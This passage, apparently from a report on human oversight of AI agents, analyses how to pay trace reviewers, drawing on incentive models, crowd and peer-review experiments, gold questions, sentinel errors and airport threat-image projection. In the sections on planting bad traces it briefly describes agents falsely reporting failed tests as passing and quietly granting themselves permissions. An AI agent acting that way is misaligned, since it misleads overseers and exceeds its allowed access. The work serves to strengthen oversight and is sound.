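Trace review resembles a task that Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) studied in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*. Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters search long, noisy records of a star's brightness for small dips that may reveal a planet. Mao and colleagues gave the same kind of work to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them by the task, by the time spent or by the number of dips they marked. The paid workers could perform about as well as the volunteers, and choosing a payment scheme meant trading quality against speed. What a crowd is paid for may therefore matter more than whether it is paid at all, because paying by the mark gives people a reason to raise false alarms and paying by the task gives them a reason to hurry.

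Scientific peer review is closer to trace review in another way, because experts spend hours on a long document, usually without pay. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to different terms. Some had six weeks to report and others had four, and one of the four-week groups also received $100 for meeting the deadline. The shorter deadline made reviews much faster, and the money made them faster still. Neither had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

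After the payments stopped, referees who had received the money were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline. This counts against the fear, suggested by older psychology experiments, that pay permanently destroys goodwill. In one experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, students paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than students who had never been paid. The results may differ because the referees were established professionals with other reasons to do the work, and because $100 is not a token sum.

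Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) tested a larger payment in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some invited reviewers $250 per review. Of those, 53% agreed, compared with 48% of those offered nothing. The paid reviews arrived about a day sooner but were no better. At these rates, offering payment to 100 people brings in five extra reviewers. If everyone who agrees delivers, this costs $13,250, or $2,650 for each extra review, because the journal also pays the 48 who would have reviewed for free.

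Paying reviewers sped up reviews in both trials and modestly raised participation in one, but did not visibly improve quality in either. The payments rewarded people for delivering a review, or for delivering it on time, so they gave reviewers little reason to do better work. The results may therefore not apply to bonuses for correct verdicts. Neither trial planted errors for reviewers to find, so pay may still have changed how many mistakes they caught.

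### When unpaid review is good enough

Unpaid review is easiest to defend when the reviewer benefits from getting the verdict right, as users do when they check work they are about to rely on. It can also work for short, interesting comparisons that many people judge independently, as long as their mistakes are mostly random and nobody with a stake in the result can cast large numbers of votes. In those conditions, a small payment is more likely to attract people who click just for the money than to improve the verdicts.

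Hiding the models' names and assigning items at random make it harder for voters with a stake in the result to choose their targets, and capping votes per person limits each voter's influence. Inviting a random sample of users to judge, rather than waiting for volunteers, brings in people who have harder tasks and no particular agenda. Judges should be able to skip an item, because people who are forced to vote often do so carelessly. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for written reasons, which may make people think and gives the organiser something to check, but also adds work and may drive some volunteers away. Zhao and colleagues also mention reputation systems, which reward volunteers with status instead of pay.

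These safeguards do little for long traces in which misbehaviour is rare. Someone has to read the dull traces, often alone, and a volunteer who passes them unread loses nothing. An organisation that relies on those verdicts should assign the traces to named people and pay for the hours of careful reading. Volunteers can still help by reporting odd behaviour they notice in their own work, as long as nobody treats the absence of a report as a pass.

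## Paying reviewers for correct verdicts

An organisation that pays reviewers for hours of careful reading can't see how carefully they read. It can instead check some of their verdicts afterwards and pay only for the correct ones. This gives reviewers a reason to try, but a weak one if the verdict they would give without trying is nearly always correct.

### How the price of effort rises

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li model a person who checks an AI's output. In trace review, the output could be a draft verdict from an automated judge, which the reviewer accepts or changes. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses a level of effort *e* between 0 and 1 and, in the simplest version of the model, catches an error with probability *e*. A reviewer who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. The submitted output is wrong only if the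 AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so it is correct with probability

1 − *p* + *pe*.

Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, which means that each extra bit of care costs more than the last. If the payer gives a reward *R* for every correct output, the reviewer expects to end up with

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

As effort rises, the expected reward grows at the rate *Rp* and the cost grows at the rate *e*. The reviewer does best by adding effort until the two rates are equal:

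*e* = *Rp*,

up to a maximum of 1. If the AI starts to make a tenth as many errors, the payer needs ten times the reward to get the same effort. The table shows what it takes to hold effort at 0.8, where the reviewer catches four errors in five.

| AI's error rate (*p*) | Reward per correct output (*R*) | Expected pay with effort 0.8 | Expected pay with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 7.84 | 7.20 |
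| 0.01 | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 799.84 | 799.20 |

In every row the careful reviewer earns 0.64 more than the lazy one, and half of that covers the cost of the effort. Both reviewers receive the rest of their pay because the AI was usually right. If full effort costs the reviewer $25, one unit is $50, and the reward at an error rate of 1% is $4,000 per output.

The same arithmetic applies without an automated judge if the lazy verdict is "pass". Then *p* is the base rate, and the reward rises as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

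A payer may reasonably decide that the bonus isn't worth the money. At an error rate of *p*, effort of 0.8 prevents 0.8*p* errors per output and costs about 0.8/*p*, so it is worth paying for only if each error does more than about 1/*p*² units of damage. That threshold is 100 units at an error rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1% and a million at 0.1%.

### How far the impossibility results reach

Yin, Su and Li prove two general theorems about such payments. One concerns linear rules, which add a fixed amount for each correct output, and reviewers who care only about their average earnings. To keep effort above any given minimum, the expected pay must be at least

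*C*/*p*,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the minimum. Random spot checks don't avoid this. If the payer checks only 5% of outputs, the reward for a correct one at an error rate of 1% has to be 1,600 instead of 80. The payer saves on checking but pays reviewers just as much.

The other theorem covers any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct, including bonuses for reaching a target and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average earnings, the expected pay must be at least

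*C* log(1/*p*).

As the error rate falls, the logarithmic bound also grows without limit, but far more slowly than the bound for linear rules. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the logarithmic bound triples, while the linear bound rises a hundredfold.

Both theorems assume that effort has rising costs and diminishing returns, that reviewers know the payment rule and the AI's error rate, and that reviewers weigh only money against effort. Their most important assumption is that pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 1%, a fee of 0.48 per output with a fine of 80 for each wrong verdict would also produce effort of 0.8. The payer would spend only 0.32 per output on average, which equals the reviewer's cost of effort, but few reviewers would accept such a fine.

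The proof of the broader theorem also requires one rule to work at every error rate. A payer who knows the rate can pay less by rewarding the reviewer only when every verdict in a batch is correct. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the payer gives 97.5 if all 100 verdicts in a batch are correct and nothing otherwise. The reviewer again chooses effort of 0.8 and has an 82% chance of earning the bonus. The expected pay for the whole batch is about 80, as much as the linear rule pays for a single output.

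This scheme would be hard to run. The payer has to know the correct answer for all 100 outputs, and the reviewer loses the whole payment over one disputed verdict. The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one. A reviewer who did so 2% of the time would get a whole batch right only about once in nine attempts.

A payer could also reward corrections instead of correct outputs. Paying 80 for each real error that the reviewer fixes leads to the same effort and costs an average of 0.64 per output, because the payment is rarely due. The theorems don't cover this scheme, since the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on the final answer. Reviewers also earn nothing for passing good work, so they may flag too much unless the payer penalises false alarms. Yin, Su and Li propose adding sentinels, which are outputs that the payer has deliberately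 made wrong, so that reviewers see errors more often than the AI makes them.

### Better AI, worse oversight

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had reached the basic result in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li treat it as a special case of their theorem on linear rules. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

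A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes how a firm might sensibly respond. The firm could delay adopting the better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because people stay more alert when they use it.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar mechanism in a model of investment projects. When AI improves, a project is more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to make working worthwhile. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is. In the effort model, a reviewer's effort depends on the error rate they believe the AI has. A reviewer who thinks an AI errs 2% of the time, when the true rate is 1%, works twice as hard for the same reward as one who knows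 the true rate.

Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose, in the effort model, that an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The payer can offer a reward of 8 on those tasks and nothing on the rest. This catches as many errors as a reward of 80 on every task, but reduces the average cost per task from about 80 to 0.78. The saving disappears if the AI also makes errors on tasks where nobody expects them.

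Cachon also recommends making inspection quicker and easier. In the model, halving the cost of effort halves the reward needed. For trace review, a tool that links a claim to the command that supports it might therefore encourage careful inspection as much as doubling the bonus would.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They judged only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the correct answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

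Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or always, and Dell'Acqua told them which accuracy to expect. The first 12 applications were practice, and the results come from the remaining 32.

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the 85%-accurate AI spent about 19. This drop of nearly 40% is close to what *e* = *Rp* predicts, since the error rate fell by 40%, from 25% to 15%. The match is probably luck, because recruiters with no AI spent only 20 seconds, even though they had to do all the work themselves.

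The effect on accuracy is less clear. Recruiters with the worse AI made about 75% of their decisions correctly and those with the better AI about 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but the evidence was still borderline.

The title also fits the accuracy figures poorly. Recruiters who had fallen asleep and copied every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. The actual recruiters overrode it on about a quarter of the applications, and the averages imply roughly seven in ten of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes someone who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but his recruiters needed better judgement about when to disagree as well as more effort.

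Everyone in this experiment had the same bonus, so the results can't show what effect a larger one would have had. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people more attentive.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found, in a fact-checking task, that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases. A firm that does this stops paying for human effort in the cases where that effort costs most. If agent traces were judged this way, nobody would be left to notice when the AI judge was confident but wrong.

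### Bonuses that made little difference

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the values as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. They scored answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

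Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many errors people caught. This is weak evidence against bonuses in general, because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from the bonus for about nine minutes of checking.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants may already have been doing their best. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that could be recognised only by applying the rules in the instructions. A bonus won't help people catch more of these errors if they misunderstand the rules.

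The experiment also varied how much work a correction took. Half the participants only had to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer of the AI's correct figures and fewer of its incorrect ones, and the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

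This is what one would expect from people who weigh the trouble of a correction against its benefit. Suppose a reviewer earns *R* for a correct verdict, and writing up a flag costs *k* in time. If the reviewer believes that a trace is bad with probability *b*, flagging is worth *bR* − *k* and passing is worth (1 − *b*)*R*. Flagging pays only if

*b* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*R*).

If a correct verdict earns $10 and writing up a flag takes $4 worth of the reviewer's time, the reviewer earns more on average by passing any trace that is less than 70% likely to be bad. In the emissions task, this incentive to pass did little harm to overall accuracy, because three of the seven scored values were right and people wrongly rejected fewer of those. It would matter more in trace review, where a miss can be much worse than a false alarm. An organisation that asks for a written explanation of every flag should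 pay for the time it takes, or ask for an equally long explanation of some passes.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. Participants with favourable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong values and were less accurate than sceptics. This fits the idea that people try less when they believe the AI is rarely wrong. However, the researchers did not assign attitudes, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

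In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind paid raters to judge whether sentences written by its Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. Raters in the bonus groups doubled their pay for an hour if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The analysis used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had especially low confidence.

Without AI help, average accuracy was 67.3% with ordinary pay and 68.9% with the bonus, a difference that chance could easily explain. Raters who saw web search results and quotations that the AI had selected scored 73.3% with ordinary pay and 72.4% with the bonus. The bonus also did not help raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. It slowed people down, so they may have tried harder without getting more answers right.

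The result was more encouraging for sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong. Raters without AI help got 61.4% of these sentences right with ordinary pay and 67.1% with the bonus. They never saw the AI's verdict, so the improvement probably reflects more care with difficult sentences. The evidence is weak, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty, and the researchers made many comparisons.

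The bonus did not stop people from relying on the AI when it was wrong. In those cases, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unassisted raters with the same bonus. An earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced this kind of over-reliance. In the DeepMind study, the assisted groups with the bonus worked a week later than the assisted groups on ordinary pay, which makes the comparison between them less secure.

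The 80% target may also have weakened the bonus's effect. A rater who is right 67% of the time has about a 9% chance of reaching 80% over thirty ratings. Improving to 72% raises this to 22%, which adds about 13% of an hour's pay, or eight minutes' worth, to the expected bonus. That pays for sixteen seconds of extra work on each of the thirty sentences. Luck matters more over fewer ratings. The 67% rater has a 36% chance of reaching the target after six, so the bonus rewards people for stopping early.

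Practice seems to have helped more than money. In a later round, when many raters had more experience with the task, unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences was 74.1%. Some weaker raters may have dropped out by then, so practice may not explain the whole increase.

### Paying people not to rely on the AI

Instead of paying more for correct answers, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paid people extra for reaching them without the AI. They start from the choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H), a person who weighs only these payoffs accepts the AI's answer whenever

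*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and a person values avoiding the effort of thinking it through at 1 penny. The person should accept the AI's answer even if the AI is 16 percentage points less likely to be right. People can therefore rely on the AI too much without being irrational or misinformed. Larger rewards reduce the problem, but it disappears only if thinking takes no effort.

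The proposed remedy is a bonus θ for each correct answer that the person reaches alone. Setting θ to λ/*P*(H) exactly compensates for the expected effort, so the person accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely as they are to be right. In practice, the payer would have to estimate how hard each item is for each person.

Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or picked their own. Sixty people received standard pay, sixty could earn a bonus on every photograph, and sixty could earn a bonus only on photographs where the AI was unsure.

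| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6 pence | 3 pence, plus 3 for solving it alone | 3 pence, plus 6 for solving it alone where a bonus applied |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
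| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but some of this independence was feigned. When every photograph carried a bonus, participants chose to solve the problem and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under standard pay. Some had presumably reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted they chose this option for the money even when they agreed with the AI.

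The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report the one-point gain over standard pay as highly significant, but individual accuracy varied by about 11 points around the average, so with sixty people in each group the gain could easily be chance. The larger gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI could easily be chance too, because individual results varied much more there. But the fall in reliance on the AI is far too large to be chance.

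People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a greater mental load. Multiplying their average accuracy by the number of photographs they completed gives about 15.4 correct answers each in five minutes, compared with 16.3 in the same time under standard pay. The bonus may still be worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to spare.

A similar scheme for trace review would pay people extra to reach a verdict without the automated judge. If they could see its verdict first, some would copy it and claim to have worked alone. Hiding the automated verdict until reviewers have given their own would prevent this copying, although they might still guess "pass".

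### Why the results differ

Some of the bonuses were too small. In Gneezy and Rustichini's student quiz, the token bonus did not help, but one ten times as large did. The prize in the emissions study was closer in size to the token bonus. Raters doing fact-checking could earn an hour's extra pay, but only if they met a target that the average rater was likely to miss.

A reward also works only if trying harder leads to better answers, as it did in the quiz. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and colleagues in which pay for performance improved crowd workers' results only on tasks where effort makes a difference. In the effort model, if extra effort does a tenth as much to catch errors, the payer must offer ten times the reward to get the same effort. Extra effort would probably have done little to catch the rule-based errors in the emissions tables or the untested refunds in the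 programming study, since many people who missed them were already trying.

Fact-checking seems to fall in between. Raters found it easier when they had the relevant quotations, which raised their unassisted accuracy by six points without any bonus. A payer with a fixed budget may therefore get more from spending it on finding evidence than on bonuses for correct answers.

The terms of the reward also matter, because people respond to exactly what it pays for. A prize for the top 10% does little to encourage someone who expects to finish in the middle. A target motivates people who are close to it but does little for those who are sure to pass or fail. The bonus for independent answers rewarded a choice on the screen, which people made whether or not they had thought independently.

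Traces probably contain some errors that reviewers would catch with more effort and others that take more skill. Before offering a bonus for accuracy, an organisation can find out which kind its reviewers are missing by asking a few of them to spend twice as long as usual on traces that experts have already examined closely. If their verdicts don't improve, the bonus is unlikely to improve them either.

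## Checking reviewers with planted cases

Even when the verdict that takes the least effort is nearly always right, an organiser can give reviewers a reason to read carefully by planting cases where that verdict is wrong.

The organiser finds or builds cases whose correct verdict it knows, mixes them unmarked into the reviewer's ordinary queue, and scores the reviewer on them alone. Depending on the score, the reviewer earns a bonus, gets more training or loses the work, and the organiser may also throw out the reviewer's other verdicts. Reviewers have to know that the queue contains planted cases and what they stand to gain from them, because secret planting measures how careful they are without giving them a reason to be more careful.

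### Gold questions

A gold question is a planted case whose correct answer is nearly certain. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses gold questions to check people who choose the better of two chatbot answers. The employer pays a base wage, uses the gold questions to estimate how much care each annotator takes, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

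Many such choices are a matter of taste, so the employer has to find the ones that aren't. Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. If it gives a probability *p* that people prefer the first answer, they score the item's certainty as

2 × |*p* − 1/2|,

which runs from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for a sure thing. The most certain items become gold questions, and experts can weed out any bad ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of items.

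They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to pick the safer of two answers in each of nine tasks. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both of the gold questions among the nine right. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like the other tasks. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence that told them which answer to select, as survey designers often do to check attention.

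Annotators who got both ordinary-looking gold questions right got 92.2% of the other seven tasks right, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking questions may distinguish accurate annotators better, but the evidence is weak. Even the wider gap is less than one task in seven, and with 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Someone who guesses also has a one in four chance of getting both gold questions right. The experiment offered everyone the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

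Choosing gold questions by a model's certainty suits annotators who work without AI help, as these did. It would be a mistake when reviewers can see a similar automated judge's verdict, because the judge probably gets most of those questions right and a reviewer could pass the test by copying it.

### Why longer tests help less than expected

More gold questions make the score more precise, but they also let annotators work out more exactly how little effort they need to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 25 gold questions, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing. With 400, luck matters less, and being right just over 83% of the time gives the same chance. An annotator who wants the bonus for the least work will make less effort as the test gets longer, letting their accuracy fall towards the pass mark.

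If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who earns the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, *n*. Because annotators drift towards the pass mark, some uncertainty remains, and people who dislike risk want compensation for it. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that under the best pass mark and bonus, the employer's shortfall, compared with being able to see effort directly, shrinks only on the order of

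1/√(*n* log *n*).

Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *How Humans Help LLMs* that pay that rises steadily with the score does better. The shortfall is then on the order of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of test items, so four times as many items cut it to about a quarter. No other payment rule improves on that rate. Both results assume that annotators can adjust their effort in small steps. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, such as reading everything or nothing, a pass mark would be better.

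### Asking the same question twice

When even experts disagree about the right answer, an organiser can repeat some items and see whether the annotator answers them the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this self-consistency check with having an expert label a sample of each annotator's work. In three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator, because many of the choices are close.

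In their model, an annotator treats a share *η* of the items with care and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator sometimes has no firm view, and *δ* is the chance of this. The two answers to a repeated item match with probability

1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

When *δ* is 0.1, an annotator's answers match 95% of the time if they are always careful, 86% if they are careful with 80% of the items, and 50% if they always guess. The organiser doesn't need an expert or need to know the correct answers.

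Giving reviewers the same trace twice catches lazy ones only if they answer at random. A reviewer who passes every trace unread is consistent and would get the top score. Reviewers may also remember an hour-long trace, or keep notes on it, and repeat their earlier verdict. Repeats are more useful for testing whether a reviewer applies a vague rule consistently, such as whether an agent "checked" a tool's output. To catch a reviewer who passes everything, the organiser needs to include traces that should be flagged.

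### Paying for planted errors

A sentinel is a task whose AI output is deliberately wrong. In trace review, it could be a bad trace paired with an automated judge's verdict of "pass". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes making a share *ρ* of all tasks sentinels and paying the reviewer a bonus *b* for each one they correct.

As before, a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *e*, at a cost of *e*²/2. Leaving aside the base fee, which doesn't depend on effort, the reviewer expects to gain

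*ρbe* − *e*²/2

per task. More effort raises the expected bonus at the rate *ρb* and the cost at the rate *e*, so the reviewer does best by setting

*e* = *ρb*,

up to a maximum of 1. The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula. With *ρ* at 0.05 and *b* at 16, effort is 0.8 and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8, or 0.64 per task, whether the AI is wrong once in ten tasks or once in a thousand. If full effort costs the reviewer $25, as in the earlier example, the bonus is $800 per sentinel caught, or $32 per trace on average. Rewarding every correct output took $4,000 per output to get the same effort at an error rate of 1%.

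Checks on ordinary items don't have this property, even if the payer checks just as many, because a reviewer who copies the AI nearly always earns the reward on an ordinary item but never on a sentinel. Suppose the payer picks 5% of ordinary outputs at random and pays 16 for each correct one. At an error rate of 1%, effort changes the result in only one of every hundred checks, so the reviewer chooses effort of 0.05 × 16 × 0.01 = 0.008. The payer spends about 0.79 per task, more than with sentinels, and gets almost no effort.

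If reviewers only choose between pass and flag, though, one could flag every trace unread and collect 0.8 per task, while a careful reviewer nets 0.32 after the cost of effort. The payer can prevent this by asking reviewers to point to the step that justifies the flag. Alternatively, it can plant an equal number of good traces and deduct 16 for each one flagged, so that flagging everything earns nothing.

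For a given share of sentinels, the payer must also divide the budget between the bonus and the base fee. Yin, Su and Li work out the best split for a payer who wants to estimate an average, such as the share of traces that contain misbehaviour. In their simplest case, the expected bonus should equal the base fee, so the bonus of 16 in the example would go with a base fee of 0.64 per task. Reviewers take too little care if the bonus is smaller than this, and a larger bonus leaves too little money to have enough traces read.

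One study combined planted cases, called sentinels, with a method for choosing which items to label. It estimated that this would save about 80% of the money needed for the same statistical precision in a survey on US presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and about 70% for data on protein structure. These figures come from simulated reviewers, programmed to make exactly the effort the formula predicts. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers made only 25% to 75% of that effort, but how people would respond remains unknown.

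Real reviewers may dislike uncertain pay. Someone who reads 40 traces a week has a 13% chance of seeing no sentinels that week. Planting four times as many sentinels, with a quarter of the bonus for each, makes pay steadier without changing the expected bonus, but then a fifth of the traces reviewers read are ones the payer already understands.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise sentinels. Their effort on an ordinary task depends on the bonus multiplied by the probability they assign to the task being a sentinel. Suppose half the sentinels are obvious fakes. Reviewers catch all of those and know that only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, so their effort on the remaining tasks falls to 0.41. The payer sees reviewers catch about 70% of the sentinels, but the reviewers catch only 41% of the AI's real errors. If reviewers could recognise every sentinel, they would make no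 effort on any other task.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted cases for decades. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the planted threat removed. If not, the bag goes for a further search.

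At many European airports, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In the United States, screeners who find too few planted images in a month can also be sent for retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

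In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), the largest study of such scores, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The threats appeared in 2.9% of the images. Screeners with better scores were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Earlier research was less clear, with a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

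It took many planted cases to tell screeners apart. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

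Twenty planted threats would therefore give a reliability of only about 0.3. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

The study shows that the scores measure real skill or care, but it doesn't show that planting threats improves either, because it had no comparison group without planted threats. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, concluded in 2017 that planting was effective at keeping screeners vigilant. This was the agency's own judgement, based on several months of data. It also concluded that the results were of little use for designing training, because the system inserts threats at random, and decided to rely on covert tests and current intelligence instead.

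Covert tests can mislead too. Grover reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the agency's own tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) also found that some airports had not submitted all their results from planted threats between 2009 and 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that the agency had not analysed the national data it did have.

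Screeners can often tell that a planted threat is odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images with threats planted among loose items in a tray, and in 8% of those with threats planted in bags.

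These flaws seem to have inflated scores only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, perhaps because the angle drew attention. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, possibly because screeners noticed this only after they had found the threat. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

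Uncluttered bags made much more difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images with few other objects to hide the threat, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary score overstates how well screeners would do against one.

### Planting bad traces

Nobody appears to have published a trial of sentinel payments for trace review. An organiser who wanted to try them would first need realistic bad traces. Yin, Su and Li suggest using the AI's past mistakes or altering its output, and both methods could work for traces.

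Planted cases could be drawn from genuine mistakes, which are bad traces that an automated judge passed and a person later caught. Because these traces are real, they contain no signs of forgery. But they include only misbehaviour that somebody found, which is probably easier to spot than what remains hidden. There may also be few such traces, and reviewers may recognise a well-known incident.

Altered traces are easier to produce in large numbers. For example, the organiser could take a trace in which an agent reported that three tests had failed and rewrite the report to say that they all passed, leaving the failures visible in the earlier test output. The edit has to fit everything that follows, because an agent that goes on to fix tests it has just reported as passing would reveal the edit. If organisers edit only final reports, reviewers will learn to compare the last message with the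 last test output and skip the rest, even though real errors often come much earlier.

An organiser could also instruct an agent to misbehave in a test environment and then remove the instruction from the trace. This avoids clumsy edits, but the agent's visible reasoning may refer to the instruction. Agents may also misbehave differently on request than they would unprompted.

Planted errors don't have to match real ones in every respect. Yin, Su and Li point out that a planted error can be unusually easy to correct and still be useful, as long as reviewers have to read just as carefully to find it. This suits trace review, where most of the work is finding the problem. The airport results suggest that organisers should worry less about small signs of forgery than about planting errors in obvious places. They could test for both by asking a few experienced reviewers to guess which traces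 in a mixed batch are planted, and by checking that reviewers miss planted errors about as often as confirmed real ones.

Sentinels should also weaken the prevalence effect. If 1% of ordinary traces are bad and 5% of the traces in the queue are sentinels, about 6% of the traces a reviewer sees are bad. Reviewers may raise more false alarms as a result. Telling them right after each sentinel whether they caught it, as airports do, could keep them motivated, but it also teaches them what sentinels look like and makes those traces harder to reuse.

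Organisers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. Reviewers who earn $800 for finding a falsified test report will look for those, and may look less closely for an agent that quietly gives itself new permissions. Organisers should therefore add new incidents to the planted cases as soon as investigators understand them.

Trace review is also far slower than baggage screening, which makes it hard to judge individual reviewers. If each trace takes an hour and sentinels make up 5% of the queue, a reviewer would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to see 100 sentinels. The number needed to judge a reviewer may differ for traces, but a handful of misses in the first month is poor evidence for dismissing someone. Bonuses can start at once, because they change a reviewer's expected earnings from the first trace onwards. An organiser can also learn sooner how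 much its reviewers miss as a group, since ten reviewers would together see 100 sentinels in five weeks.

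## Paying reviewers for agreement with one another

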